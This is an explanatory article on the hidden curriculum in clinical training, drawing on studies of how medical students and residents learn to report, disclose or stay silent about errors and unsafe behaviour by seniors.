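# The hidden curriculum and safety teaching in clinical training

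## What is the hidden curriculum, and where in a doctor's training does it arise?

The hidden curriculum is what students learn from the way an institution runs, rather than from what its courses set out to teach. The phrase dates from the 1960s, when an American educator used it about primary schools. It has been a standard term in medical education since the 1990s, and writers there use it to explain how a young doctor can pass every course on honesty, consent and safety and then fail to follow that teaching at work.

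Hafferty, Gaufberg and O'Donnell (2015) describe one such case in *The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in "On Doctoring" Courses*. Medical schools teach that a doctor needs a patient's consent before examining her. On the obstetrics ward, an older attending (the senior doctor responsible for a patient and for supervising trainees) offered students the chance to practise pelvic examinations on anaesthetised women who were about to have surgery and had not agreed to this. Two students told him that it troubled them, but he carried on, saying that anyone who comes to a teaching hospital has consented through the general form, that the examination did no harm and that the women would never know.

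The students took the matter to a confidential discussion group, part of their course on interviewing, examination and professional conduct. Some of the men pointed out that patients often refused to be examined by them, and that they were short of practice. After a long debate, the group decided that students would examine only women whom they had met before the operation and who had specifically agreed. The students then told the attending what they had decided.

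Nothing in this story is secret, and the attending may well have thought of the offer as generous teaching. He had reasons and he gave them. The students still came away with two incompatible lessons about consent, one from a course and one from the man in charge of the ward. Most graduates recognise the experience in some form. Lehmann, Sulmasy and Desai (2018), in *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism*, a position paper of the American College of Physicians, cite a national questionnaire in which more than half of the 2016 graduating class reported a disconnect between what they had learned about professional behaviour and what they saw faculty do. (That figure counts anyone who noticed a gap, whether it was a rude remark or a concealed injury.)

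### The training ladder

Having the discussion group was lucky, because students usually face such a moment alone, in front of someone who will grade them. Who grades whom changes as a trainee advances. The pattern below is the usual American one. In Britain, the medical course often lasts five years, and an attending is called a consultant.

| Stage | Where the trainee works | Who judges the trainee | What depends on the judgment |
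|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom years (about two) | Lecture halls, laboratories, simulated patients | Course teachers, mostly by examination | Entry to the wards |
| Clerkships (about two years, in blocks of weeks) | Hospital wards and clinics | Attendings, with the residents' opinions | Grades, the dean's letter, a residency place |
| Residency (three years or more; the first-year resident is an intern) | Wards, clinics, operating rooms | Attendings and the programme director | Promotion, certification, references |
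| Attending | The same places, now in charge | Colleagues and department heads | Reappointment and reputation |

During clerkships, the people who show students how doctors behave on the ward also write their assessments. Their comments may appear in the dean's letter, the summary that a school sends to residency programmes. Hafferty and colleagues think it is reasonable for students to fear offending these people. Earlier in training, by contrast, a student can disagree with a lecturer and still pass the examination.

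In a commentary written on finishing medical school in San Francisco in 2004, Daniel Mason explained that a student who notices an error can only take it to someone more senior, either the resident or the attending. Mason knew of classmates and friends who had kept quiet about a non-sterile procedure or a rushed conversation about end-of-life wishes because they feared mockery, an unhelpful consultant or a bad evaluation. Yet in four years Mason had never heard of a student being punished for reporting. The fear can evidently keep students quiet even when they know of few cases of punishment.

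Fear of a poor evaluation may lead some students to act improperly. *Unmet Needs* (2010), a report from the Lucian Leape Institute, an American patient-safety think tank, describes an anonymous survey answered by 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six Pennsylvania schools in 1992 and 1993. Students who had witnessed unethical behaviour were more likely to say that they had acted improperly themselves for this reason. The link is somewhat uncertain because the students were reporting their own motives, and fear of a grade is a more comfortable explanation than indifference.

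The clinical years look different from the classroom years in Britain too. Lempp and Seale (2004), in *The hidden curriculum in undergraduate medical education*, interviewed 36 students across all five years of one medical school. Twenty-one described a total of 29 incidents of humiliation, typically on ward rounds when a student could not answer a question that a doctor kept repeating. Senior doctors were responsible for three quarters of the incidents. Sixteen of the 23 clinical students saw medicine as defined by competition rather than cooperation, compared with two of the 13 who had not yet reached the wards. The sample is small, and the study compares different students at different stages instead of following the same students through their training. The study also found that 26 of the 36 students named particular teachers who had encouraged and inspired them, which accounts of the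 hidden curriculum tend to omit.

Most of this learning happens on the ward, but it begins earlier. Hafferty and colleagues collected students' online comments about their "doctoring" courses, which teach communication and professional conduct. One student described the weekly session as, in effect, a three-day weekend. Another said their professor began every other sentence by apologising that the material was common sense. When a school schedules such a course around anatomy, it shows students who have not yet met a patient that the course matters less.

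### What safety courses ask of a trainee

Formal safety teaching covers four main duties. Trainees should report errors, including near misses, which are errors that could have caused harm but did not. They should make sure the patient or family is told about an error, a practice known as disclosure. Anyone who sees something unsafe should speak up at the time to the person who can stop it. When something has gone wrong, trainees should look for causes in the system before blaming a person.

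The last of these owes most to *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the American Institute of Medicine, which traced most harm from care to badly designed processes rather than negligent individuals. If two drugs come in near-identical vials and sit side by side on a shelf, sacking the nurse who confuses them doesn't remove the hazard. The demand to report near misses follows from the same reasoning, since they can reveal such hazards before anyone gets hurt. Wu and Busch (2019), in *Patient safety*, warn that people who blame only the system may stop changing their own habits.

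Wu and Busch also list the eleven topics that the World Health Organization wants such courses to cover, including teamwork, infection control, medication safety, learning from errors and openness with patients. Little time is available for this teaching. At Johns Hopkins University, first-year students took a ten-hour course, and second-years later had three days of teaching shortly before they moved to the wards. A British course for senior students lasted five hours. Students can still learn the intended lessons from courses this short. In *Exploring medical and nursing students' perceptions about a patient safety course* (2024), medical and nursing students said they had learned to report errors through the hospital's system and to disclose them to patients.

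Many students, though, get no such course. *Patient safety topics, especially the second victim phenomenon, are neglected* (2023) analysed university curricula across Europe and found that 60% of the medical schools covered no patient safety topics. (A "second victim" is a clinician left distressed by an error.) One young doctor interviewed for *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* (2025) could remember university teaching about patients' complaints but none about what to do after making a mistake. So when a new resident fails to report an error, somebody has to check whether a school ever taught the resident to report it before claiming that the ward overrode the classroom, because the ward may have given the only lesson on reporting.

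### From primary schools to medical schools

The idea of a hidden curriculum began in work on American primary schools. In *The Daily Grind*, a chapter of the 1968 book *Life in Classrooms*, Philip Jackson asked what children learn from the parts of the school day that nobody mentions at home, such as waiting, lining up and raising a hand. Jackson argued that these matter because children spend so long in class, about a thousand hours a year and some seven thousand before junior high school. Someone who attended a one-hour church service every Sunday would need 150 years to match that total. During those school years, every child has to come to terms with what Jackson called crowds, praise and power, that is, living among many others, being constantly evaluated and being under someone's authority.

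David Labaree draws a further lesson from Jackson's chapter, that outward compliance is usually enough. His example is a teacher saying "Don't let me see you do that again," which, taken literally, forbids only getting caught. Staff learn much the same lesson in a hospital where everyone signs the checklist but few people carry it out.

Benson Snyder, a psychiatrist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the idea to higher education in *The Hidden Curriculum* (1970). Silbey (2017), in *The Fundamental Challenge Facing Higher Education Today*, summarises his finding that MIT undergraduates faced both explicit demands, such as finishing their assignments, and unstated norms about the performance really expected of them. The gap between the two made students anxious and alienated, and many came to treat their education as a game to master. LibreTexts' *The Hidden Curriculum*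 describes one of their tactics, "selective negligence", in which students who could not do all the set work skipped parts of it to cope. Snyder's students were adults who could work out an institution's priorities and act on them, so they resemble students on a ward more than Jackson's schoolchildren do.

Hafferty and Franks (1994) brought the idea of the hidden curriculum into medicine with *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*. Doctors and the public were then calling for more ethics courses. Hafferty and Franks argued that all of medical training is moral training and constantly shapes students' character. In their view, formal ethics teaching is a small part of that training, and most of what determines a doctor's professional identity lies elsewhere, so an ethics course has to fit into the rest of the training to have a chance of working. They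 were disagreeing with the many people in medicine who doubted that ethics courses could do much, on the view that a school can teach facts about ethics but cannot shape a student's character. The paper is a theoretical argument with no measurements, but it influenced what others went on to study.

### Three curricula and one drug error

Four years later, *Beyond curriculum reform* (Hafferty, 1998) set out the version of the idea that most medical writers have since used. Hafferty argued that a century of reform had changed courses but left doctors' training fundamentally the same, because reformers had focused on what schools teach and neglected what students learn. Hafferty described three overlapping curricula in a medical school. The formal curriculum is what the school officially teaches and examines. The informal curriculum is the unscripted teaching that happens between people as they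 work. The hidden curriculum is the set of lessons built into the institution's structure and customs. Hafferty advised looking for it in a school's policies, evaluation, resource allocation, and slang.

A made-up case shows how the parts differ. A clerkship student sees a patient receive double the intended dose of a blood pressure drug. The patient is dizzy for an evening and recovers. Nobody files an incident report or tells her about the error.

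In the formal curriculum, a lecturer has already told the student to report the error, make sure the patient hears about it, and ask how a double dose got past the prescriber, the pharmacy and the nurse.

Students learn the informal curriculum from what doctors say and do during everyday work. For example, a resident may tell a student in the corridor that a patient is fine and that reporting an incident would only upset people. The next morning, the student watches the attending ask the patient how she slept and move on to the next bed without mentioning the incident. Remarks like the resident's are common. *Professional Socialization in Medicine* (Vaidyanathan, 2015) quotes a student whose mentor advised never asking doctors anything one could look up, and staying out of the way. Students also copy the people around them who seem to be succeeding, often without meaning to.

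The hidden curriculum would be at work even if the resident and the attending had said nothing. Hafferty's four places might turn up the following on this ward:

- **Policy:** the reporting system accepts notices from staff, and students have no login.
- **Evaluation:** the clerkship grading form has lines for knowledge and punctuality, and none for raising a safety concern.
- **Resources:** one overworked officer reads the reports, so nobody who files one ever gets an answer.
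- **Slang:** to file a report is to "write someone up", which makes a notice about a drug chart sound like a charge against a colleague.

The third closely resembles something that happened to Mason, who found a colonoscopy report filed under the wrong patient's name and tried to have it corrected. Each office passed the call to another until it reached an answering machine.

Hafferty and colleagues add a "null" curriculum, meaning what students learn from silence. For example, if nobody on the ward ever mentions near misses, students may conclude that near misses are unimportant.

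Separating these layers matters because they need different fixes. The resident's advice stops when the resident leaves the ward, but the next group still learns from the grading form. Another lecture on reporting would change neither the advice nor the form. The layers do affect each other, since the resident may have learned that advice from an earlier grading form.

The hidden curriculum may not fully explain why trainees stay silent about their errors. In *Disclosing Errors*, Jason Han (2017) describes telling the team, during the first week of an internal medicine clerkship, that a scan had ruled out a clot in a patient's lung. Han then realised that the scan was several years old, but waited hours to tell the team and never told the patient. A new scan found no clot, but the patient's diagnosis came half a day late. No senior had advised Han to stay silent. Han mentions hierarchy and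 the fear of poor evaluations, which belong to the hidden curriculum, but writes more about shame, guilt and feeling inept. A new doctor would probably have these feelings even in a very well-run hospital.

Researchers disagree about where one layer ends and the next begins, and some now doubt that a term as flexible as "hidden curriculum" explains much. They disagree mainly about how to classify the example that senior clinicians set. Lehmann and colleagues list role models under the hidden curriculum, because senior clinicians seldom mean to teach by their manner. Hafferty and colleagues want to keep "hidden" for what people have stopped noticing, and they count workarounds that everybody on a ward knows about as informal. From here on, "informal curriculum" means what people pass on by remark and example, whether they mean to or not, and "hidden curriculum" means what the institution rewards,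 punishes and ignores. Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. When Wu and Busch write that a hidden curriculum "sabotages" classroom teaching about safety, they mean both the behaviour of senior colleagues and the culture of blame around them. A study with "hidden curriculum" in its title may cover only what a resident said to a student.

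## What do trainees learn to do after an error?

After an error, a trainee can discuss it with colleagues, file an incident report with the hospital or disclose it to the patient. "Being open about errors" can mean any of these, and a resident can do one for years without doing the other two. Surgeons were strict about discussing errors long before medical schools taught patient safety as a subject. The sociologist Charles Bosk observed these discussions in the 1970s, when he spent 18 months following a surgical training team in Chicago on ward rounds, to conferences and into the operating room.

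### The errors that surgeons forgave

Bosk's *Forgive and Remember* (1979) sorts surgeons' errors into four kinds, and a surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery has illustrated them with examples. A technical error is a failure of skill, such as a stitch that leaks. A judgmental error is a wrong choice of treatment, and surgeons usually call a choice wrong only after the patient has done badly. A normative error is a failure of duty, as when a junior does not tell a senior about a patient's setback or sleeps through a pager call. A quasi-normative error breaks one attending's own rule. During the writer's residency, one chest surgeon insisted on a silk stitch and a dry dressing to hold a chest tube in place, and another insisted on synthetic thread and Vaseline gauze. Neither accepted the other's method, so residents had to find out who was on call before they put in a tube.

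Surgeons forgave technical and judgmental errors fairly readily because they regarded surgery as an imperfectly applied science in which everyone eventually makes mistakes. They discussed these errors at a conference, and the attending took most of the responsibility. Normative errors, such as sleeping through a call, troubled them more because the resident might be putting personal comfort ahead of the patient.

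The attending's position explains much of the difference. Attendings are responsible for patients whom residents watch day and night, so they depend on what residents tell them. If a resident nicks a blood vessel and phones at once, the attending can still repair the damage and learns that this resident reports mistakes. If the resident hides it, the attending finds out late and has to doubt every earlier reassurance, which can make a forgivable slip much worse.

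This is a demanding standard of honesty, but residents owed it to the attending. Someone who phoned at two in the morning had met it in full, whether or not the patient ever heard about the error or anyone filed a report. Quasi-normative errors taught something less useful. A resident who gets into trouble over the wrong thread as well as over a missed call may conclude that standards belong to whoever is on duty. (The surgeon defends these personal rules, on the grounds that residents learn several techniques this way and can later keep the best.)

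### What the morbidity and mortality conference taught

Bosk saw the morbidity and mortality conference as a ritual as well as a lesson. Surgeons presented recent deaths and complications and answered for their decisions in front of colleagues, which helped unite an independent-minded profession. Even people who usually kept others waiting cleared their schedules to attend. The surgeon Pauline Chen, who retells Bosk's findings in *Morbidity and Mortality* (Virginia Quarterly Review), thinks little has changed since. In Chen's experience, the surgeons in the room almost always conclude that the attending is responsible for the death.

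Chen's own turn came in her second year of residency. A patient recovering from the removal of his oesophagus pulled out his breathing tube during the night. Chen cut a new airway in his neck, but it was too late, and she stopped trying to revive him after 45 minutes. The senior resident arrived, complained that the team would now have to explain the death at the conference, and told Chen to present the case. She faced one question after another there until the department chief asked how she accounted for the death, then answered for her. He had talked to everyone involved and blamed the temporary intensive care unit, saying nobody could have properly watched a patient in that corner room. Another attending added that one of her own patients had been poorly monitored in the same room. A few colleagues slapped Chen on the back, and the matter was closed.

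The chief looked beyond the individual to the system, as safety courses teach. But another surgeon had also had trouble with that room, and in Chen's account this came up only when colleagues discussed a death there. Incident reports are meant to identify such a hazard the first time it affects a patient.

At the conference, residents learn how to account for an error to other doctors. They also see attendings accept blame in front of colleagues, which sets a good example. Patients and families do not attend, however, so they do not hear the admission unless somebody repeats it to them.

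The residents interviewed for *Promoting a culture of sharing the error* worked in Japanese hospitals that held informal meetings about errors, but they still found it difficult to share their own.

### Errors that attendings never heard about

*Creating Learning Cultures Around Mistakes for Residents*, by Hoff, Pohl and Bartfield, examines what residents did about errors that never reached a conference. It reports on fieldwork at an American teaching hospital in 2002 and 2003, about thirty years after Bosk's. Hoff, a health researcher, shadowed a trauma surgery team for about 125 hours, an intensive care team for about 90 and an emergency department for about 40, looking for errors and near misses and watching what people did next.

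In surgery and intensive care, Hoff found what he called a "no surprises" rule, which Bosk's surgeons would have recognised. A resident's most important job was to keep seniors informed about every patient, and the teams updated a list of patients, problems and test results several times a day. Yet attending surgeons never learned of seven of the 15 errors and near misses that Hoff saw on the surgical ward.

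These findings are compatible, because the "no surprises" rule can work well for adverse events and still let harmless errors go unreported. Of the surgical residents' 20 errors and near misses, 10 happened when nobody else could see, and none of those 10 harmed a patient. A resident could leave out such an error, keep the list accurate and still obey the rule, because nothing about the patient had changed.

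In intensive care, by contrast, the attending eventually heard about 19 of 21 mistakes. Residents there would have found a mistake hard to hide, because rounds took three to five hours and the attending had to question them in detail to complete the unit's paperwork, so they weren't necessarily more honest. Surgical attendings mostly responded to mistakes with anger, while those in intensive care responded with a mixture of anger, instruction and support. Emergency physicians were mostly supportive but did the talking themselves.

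Hoff and colleagues also counted how often people did what management theorists recommend after an error, such as asking why it happened or sharing the experience with others. The surgical team did so on 21% of possible occasions, and the intensive care team on 41%. Across both teams, people forgave themselves on 17 of 18 possible occasions. Safety courses teach people to consider how the surrounding system contributed to an error, but nobody did this on any of the ten occasions when they could have. The percentages are rough because the researchers decided for themselves which responses each error called for and watched each team for only two or three weeks.

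### Whom residents tell

Forgiving oneself can turn into making excuses. In *Managing medical mistakes*, Mizrahi (1984) described how internal medicine residents denied that something was a mistake, since medicine has so many grey areas, or discounted it by blaming the patient, the disease or another doctor. When a mistake was too serious for that, they distanced themselves from it, for example by reflecting that it happens to every doctor. The physicians in *On the Prospects for a Blame Free Medical Culture* (2009) did nearly the opposite, seeing error as a personal failing and blaming themselves, partly because colleagues find it easier to forgive someone who accepts the fault. Neither habit encourages anyone to find out how an error happened, such as how a double dose got past the pharmacy.

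Wu, Folkman and colleagues (2003), in *Do house officers learn from their mistakes?*, a reprint of a 1991 paper, quantified what residents do after a mistake. In 1989 they wrote to 254 residents in three American internal medicine programmes and asked each to describe their most significant mistake of the past year. They received 114 descriptions, a response rate of 45%. Many of the mistakes were serious, and 31% of the residents who replied said the patient had died, although some of these patients were already so ill that the mistake may not have been the cause.

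Eighty-eight per cent of the residents had discussed the mistake with a doctor who did not supervise them, 54% with the attending, and 24% with the patient or family. Only 5% had told nobody. So barely half had done even what Bosk's surgeons required, which was to tell the attending.

These figures probably make residents look better than they were. Wu and colleagues suspected that residents who did not reply were more defensive than those who did. They also asked only about mistakes for which residents felt responsible, which left out any that residents had already denied or explained away in the ways Mizrahi described.

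Conferences played a smaller part than Bosk's work might suggest. Fewer than a third of the mistakes came up at a morning report or a morbidity and mortality conference. In about half of those cases, the resident said that "the tough issues were not addressed". One resident complained that the committee had ignored overwork. Another had dreaded presenting her mistake but felt afterwards she had earned more respect than she would have for a brilliant diagnosis.

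Residents reported more constructive changes in how they worked, such as checking data themselves or asking for advice, if they had accepted responsibility for the mistake and discussed it more widely. As Wu and colleagues point out, the same temperament might lead a person both to talk and to improve, so this is weak evidence that talking caused the improvement.

A note in the patient's medical record tells the next doctor what happened, but it may not reach the hospital's reporting system or the patient. Rosenthal, Cornett and Sutcliffe (2005), in *Beyond the medical record*, interviewed 26 residents about 73 cases involving error. Fewer than half of the errors appeared in the record, and about a third were discussed but not documented. Anyone who counts errors from records alone will therefore miss many that the team discussed.

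Residents say they learn least about telling the patient. The Danish residents interviewed for *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* worked in a fairly egalitarian system. Their formal teaching about errors mainly covered complaints and the national reporting system, and they remembered little or no teaching on how to tell a patient. Most of them heard about errors in the junior doctors' office or during breaks on courses. One recalled colleagues gossiping about a case in which staff left a suicidal patient alone and the patient nearly died in a second attempt, but could not remember any official discussion of it.

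Another resident had made an error in a patient's treatment and did not know how to tell the patient. He asked an older colleague, who offered to do it and took him along. The resident stood in the corner "like a little naughty schoolboy" while his colleague told the patient plainly that there had been a mistake and that they were sorry. The resident said he had learned a lot from it. Wu and colleagues had suggested that the senior and junior doctors tell the patient together, but the Danish residents described such help as rare.

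Trainees seem to get better at disclosing errors in places that teach the skill. In *Learning Through Experience*, 49 residents scored better on disclosing errors than an earlier group of 42. The later group credited workshops, conferences, watching others and talking cases through afterwards. A high score shows that a resident can disclose an error well, but not that they will do so on a busy ward when the attending would rather not.

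### What students see and what they report

Students have fewer chances than residents to make serious errors, but they see many of them. In *Medical Students' Exposure and Response to Error on the Wards*, Gold (2009) surveyed Yale students who had finished their third year, the main year of clerkships, and 99 of 206 (48%) gave usable answers. Gold defined an error as a failure to carry out a treatment plan correctly or the choice of a wrong plan. Ninety-two per cent of the students had seen at least one error that harmed a patient, and nearly half had seen one that caused major harm. Gold did not check these judgments against patients' records, and students who had seen errors may have been more likely to reply.

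Most of the students did not know what the hospital expected of them. Seventy per cent disagreed with the statement "I feel confident that I know how to report an error". (Gold's discussion section mistakenly reports that almost 70% knew how, but the abstract and the table of answers both show the opposite.) More than three quarters were unsure which errors to report, and a similar share were unsure whom to tell in different circumstances.

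Gold also asked about errors that the team had not acknowledged or disclosed. Sixty-eight students had seen one, and 49 of them had told someone. Of those 49, 71% told another student, 55% a resident and only 18% the attending. Yet 92% of all the students said they would tell the attending about a hypothetical error affecting one of their patients. A study by Kaldjian and colleagues that Gold cites found a similar gap among qualified doctors. In that study, 97% of faculty and residents said they would disclose an error that caused minor harm, but 19% admitted that they had failed to disclose a real one.

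Gold's question counts both discussing an error and reporting it as "telling", but an earlier survey at the University of Missouri-Columbia, which Gold cites, measured them separately. Among students there who had seen an error, 71% told a peer, 56% a resident and 46% a member of the faculty, while 7% used the electronic reporting system. The students were fairly willing to discuss errors, even with seniors, but few filed a report that the hospital could act on.

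Disclosure to the patient should be judged differently, because a student who says nothing may be doing the right thing. Only 35% of the Yale students agreed that they would tell the patient or family about an error they had observed. Some wrote that it was not their place, since they were not the doctor in charge. That is reasonable, because a student may not know everything that happened and the attending may be about to explain it. But students who never sit in on such a conversation will later have to lead one without having seen it done. *The attitudes and experiences of trainees regarding disclosing medical errors to patients* (White, Gallagher and Krauss, 2008) found that many trainees had already disclosed an error but few had received any training in disclosure. According to Gold, a third of the residents in that survey had received training, and 92% were interested in it.

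More recent surveys have had similar results. Pappa, Xymitidis and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety ‘Through Undergraduate Medical Students' Eyes’*, invited every student at the medical school in Thessaloniki, Greece, and 638 (32%) took part. Forty-eight per cent believed they had witnessed an error during their training. The share would probably be higher among students on the wards, because more than half of the respondents were still in their preclinical years. The figure also depends on what counts as an error. When 81 students described what they had seen, nearly half the descriptions concerned hygiene, such as a catheter inserted without sterile gloves. The students rated their knowledge of how to report an error at an average of 1.8 out of 5, the lowest score on the questionnaire.

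Dental students are a useful comparison because they treat patients themselves early in their training. *Incident and Adverse-Event Reporting in Undergraduate Dental Education* (Padmanabhan, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies from 11 countries. The most striking figures come from a survey of 323 dentistry and dental-assisting students in Turkey (Saraç Atagün and Çardakcı Bahar, 2025), in which 42.4% had witnessed a medical error and 3.4% had reported one. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at most about one witness in twelve had filed a report, which is close to the Missouri figure.

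Several students may have seen the same error, and a supervisor may have reported it. The students also had limited awareness of the notification system. The result therefore does not show that eleven out of twelve students chose to stay silent. The review covers small and varied studies, most of which rely on students' self-reports, and Padmanabhan and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality.

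### Not knowing how to report, and having learned not to

A student who has never seen the reporting form and a student who has decided not to use it look identical in a count of reports. Only the second has learned silence in the sense that writers on the hidden curriculum usually mean. Gold's survey helps here, because it asked students why they had told nobody about an unacknowledged error. They could give several reasons. Sixty-four per cent had been unsure whether it was an error at all, and 43% had not known whom to tell. But 43% feared that the team would be upset with them, and 29% feared a bad evaluation or grade. (The numbers are tiny. The percentages fit a group of 28 students, although only 19 had told nobody, so some of the others must have answered as well.)

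So uncertainty was at least as common as fear among these students, who had received little teaching about errors. Yale's only organised teaching on errors for all students was a three-hour session at the end of the fourth year, which they had not yet reached. Sixteen students said they had received some training in how to respond to errors, and 56% of them felt confident that they knew how to report one, compared with 26% of the rest. This suggests that simple teaching could solve part of the problem, although students who feel confident about reporting errors may still not report them.

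The Greek survey also points towards ignorance. If students were learning on the wards that honesty is dangerous, clinical students should be more cynical than preclinical students. They were slightly less inclined to expect fair treatment after admitting an error (3.2 out of 5, against 3.4), but the difference could be chance. They were just as likely to think that reporting forms improve safety. Pappa and colleagues compared different students at one point in time, and very few were in their final year, so they could have missed a change that comes late. But about half of all the students expected a culture of blame, and many of these had not yet worked on a ward, so some of the fear evidently begins before ward work.

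There is also good evidence that some trainees expect to suffer for being open about errors. Bowman, Neeman and Sehgal (2013), in *Enculturation of unsafe attitudes and behaviors*, gave senior medical students an adapted version of a questionnaire that American hospitals use to measure safety culture among their staff. The students generally thought well of the teamwork and supervision on their wards, but they were uncomfortable reporting errors and worried that people would hold errors against them. This suggests that trainees may keep quiet about errors even on wards they are happy with.

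Martinez and Lehmann (2013) compared surgical residents with others at two large academic medical centres. Of the 435 residents they approached, 253 replied (58%).

| Residents' answers | Surgical (66) | Other (187) |
|---|---|---|
| Had sometimes or often seen a colleague suffer harsh treatment, such as humiliation, for an error | 39% | 20% |
| Expected harsh treatment if they admitted an error | 35% | 12% |
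| Believed they had to compromise their own values when dealing with errors | 11% | 2% |
| Felt free to tell the team their concerns about errors | 70% | 83% |

The group that had seen more harshness also expected more of it, as one would predict if residents learn by watching what happens to each other. The difference could also arise because people who choose surgery differ from the start, or because anxious residents notice more harshness. Most surgical residents did not expect harsh treatment and felt free to speak to the team. Bosk's account of forgiveness may still hold for them, since a surgeon can shout at a resident over a torn vessel in the morning and trust the same resident with the next patient in the afternoon. But the resident may still want to avoid being shouted at next time.

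Thirteen per cent of the residents whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said that, as a result of their mistake, they now kept mistakes to themselves. These residents knew that there had been an error and whom to tell, but had learned from experience not to. Defensive changes like this were more common among residents who felt that their institution had been judgmental.

Outright instructions to keep quiet seem less common. Only one of the Yale students gave a senior doctor's discouragement as a reason for silence. But Martinez and Lo, whose study Gold cites, analysed 147 student essays about errors and found that senior doctors had talked some students out of speaking to the patient.

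Some trainees know how to report an error and are not especially afraid to, but don't because the error seems too small or the report seems pointless. In an Iranian study that Padmanabhan and colleagues reviewed, dental students often failed to report their own injuries from needles and other sharp objects because they considered them insignificant. They were unlikely to be protecting a senior, since they were the ones injured. One Danish resident complained that people who report a fault in the system seldom hear what anyone did about it.

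Trainees can also remain unaware of how to report errors because they rarely see it done on the ward. In Thessaloniki, preclinical students rated their knowledge of how to report an error at 1.8 out of 5, and clinical students rated theirs at 1.9. Time on the wards had apparently added almost nothing, which seems unlikely if students had regularly watched doctors file reports. By contrast, one of the Danish residents worked in a practice where adverse events were a fixed item at the monthly staff meeting. The staff discussed what had gone wrong and decided together whether to report it, which the resident found very educational.

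## Why do trainees stay silent when a senior does something unsafe?

Hospitals learn from incident reports after an error, but to prevent harm a trainee has to speak up before it happens. On a ward, that often means speaking up to the senior who is about to cause it.

Joshua Liao was a medical student on a labour ward when a resident told him to deliver the placenta after a fairly complicated birth. He did not know how to do it and was afraid to say so. The umbilical cord tore, the mother bled, and the attending had to step in. In the commotion the resident got a telling-off and someone asked Liao to leave the room. He spent another two weeks in obstetrics and never heard anyone mention what had happened. Liao, Thomas and Bell (2014), in *Speaking up about the dangers of the hidden curriculum*, use the case to argue that subtle pressures of this kind may hold back patient safety as much as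 openly outrageous behaviour does. (Jordi Varela (2015) retells it in *The hidden curriculum*, on a blog about clinical management.)

The resident took a risk by giving the job to a beginner, and only Liao knew how large that risk was. Saying "I've never done this" would have been enough. He could hardly have been wrong about that, and he would not have been accusing anyone. In *Vulnerability as strength*, Munyikwa recognised the problem from safety classes at medical school, where teachers recommended open communication and classmates described being scared out of it on the wards. Munyikwa thinks students are ashamed to show uncertainty. Seniors tell them there are no stupid questions, but students suspect they will be judged for asking one.

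Most situations are less clear than Liao's. A trainee who sees something that looks unsafe has to judge whether it is, whether anyone will listen, and how speaking up might hurt them, perhaps through a lower grade. Nobody works through these questions in order during an operation, but they are worth separating because a promise about grades won't persuade a student who expects to be ignored to speak up.

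### Am I right?

Wachter (2005), in *Low on the Totem Pole*, discusses a fourth-year student who went to watch a heart operation on a child. He saw a member of the team insert a urinary catheter without first cleaning the skin. The student was new to the operating room and supposed that people did things differently with children, so he said nothing. Three days after the operation the patient had a fever and bacteria in her urine. (Catheters can cause infections even when staff insert them properly, so speaking up might not have spared her.)

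A newcomer can't easily tell a lapse from a local custom, and some customs do vary from one attending to the next, like surgeons' rules about chest tubes. Experience doesn't entirely solve this problem. In *Speaking up*, Srivastava (2013) describes two physicians who each doubted that a patient was fit for surgery but said nothing, and who learned of each other's doubts only after he died. Each may have taken the other's silence as a sign that there was nothing to worry about.

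Doubt doesn't fully explain the silence, because students can expect to keep quiet even when they understand the danger and a senior breaks a rule that every student knows. Schwappach, Sendlhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital*, asked students in Graz, Austria, to imagine a ward round. The attending shakes hands with a patient who has recently had surgery, then moves to examine the wound without putting on gloves or disinfecting his hands. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students on average rated the risk to the patient at 4.9, their own likelihood of saying something at 2.3 and their discomfort at 6.0.

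Students who saw more danger in the scenario were somewhat more likely to say they would speak up, but those who found it more realistic were less likely to, perhaps because they had seen similar situations so often that they seemed normal.

The same students also described what they had actually done in the previous four weeks. About two thirds had had a specific concern about patient safety. Sixty-one per cent had kept such a concern to themselves at least once, and 47% had raised one at least once, so a fair number must have done both. Whatever silences students, it doesn't silence the same student every time. These figures come from 326 volunteers. (The paper gives a response rate of 24%, but 326 of the 1,524 students invited is 21%.)

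In Graz, 68% of students in their ninth term or later had held back a concern, compared with 48% of those in their fifth or sixth term. The wards may have taught the older students to stay silent, but more of them had also observed a potentially harmful error in the past month (59%, against 36% of the younger students). When Schwappach and colleagues allowed for other factors, a student's term made no clear difference to whether they expected to challenge the attending about his hand hygiene.

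### Will anyone listen?

The student who saw the catheter eventually mentioned it on the ward round after the infection appeared. Two attendings then took him aside separately. One told him he should not have brought it up on rounds, where the family might overhear, and the other said he should have spoken up at the time. Neither thanked him. The second attending was right and may have meant to be supportive, but a student who hears both rebukes could conclude that there is no good time to speak up.

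Wachter uses the term "authority gradient" for the difference in status that makes it hard to pass a warning upwards. People at the top may not notice how steep it is. Wachter describes a survey of operating room staff by Sexton and colleagues, in which nearly 80% of attending surgeons but only 10% of anaesthesia residents thought teamwork was strong. Sexton also asked surgeons and airline pilots whether they would want a colleague to question an apparent mistake. Virtually all the pilots said yes, but nearly half the surgeons said they would not want coworkers to raise safety concerns during an operation. A resident who assumes that a surgeon doesn't want to hear a concern will therefore quite often be correct.

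In Graz, more than a third of the students said one reason they didn't speak up was that it was useless. They rated their supervisors' encouragement to raise concerns at 2.9 out of 7, slightly lower than the encouragement they got from other colleagues. But one student described telling a senior doctor, in front of everyone, that his elbow had touched the X-ray machine. The doctor was grumpy at first, but then he put on fresh sterile clothes, told everyone in the room to take the student as a role model, and thanked the student again after the operation. In perhaps half a minute, he showed everyone present that speaking up could be welcomed.

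### What will it cost me?

The most common worry among students in Graz, shared by 69%, was that they could not predict how the person would react. This is a little different from expecting punishment. A student who has seen one surgeon say thank you and another shout may keep quiet rather than find out how a third will react.

Bowman and colleagues found that students could like their ward and still dread admitting errors. Their questionnaire also asked about speaking up, and 121 of the 170 fourth-year students they approached in San Francisco answered. Fifty-six per cent said they would not speak up if they saw a possible adverse event, 55% were afraid to ask questions when something did not seem right, and 48% felt that people held mistakes against them. The fear of asking questions is probably the most worrying result, because a question is the mildest way to challenge someone.

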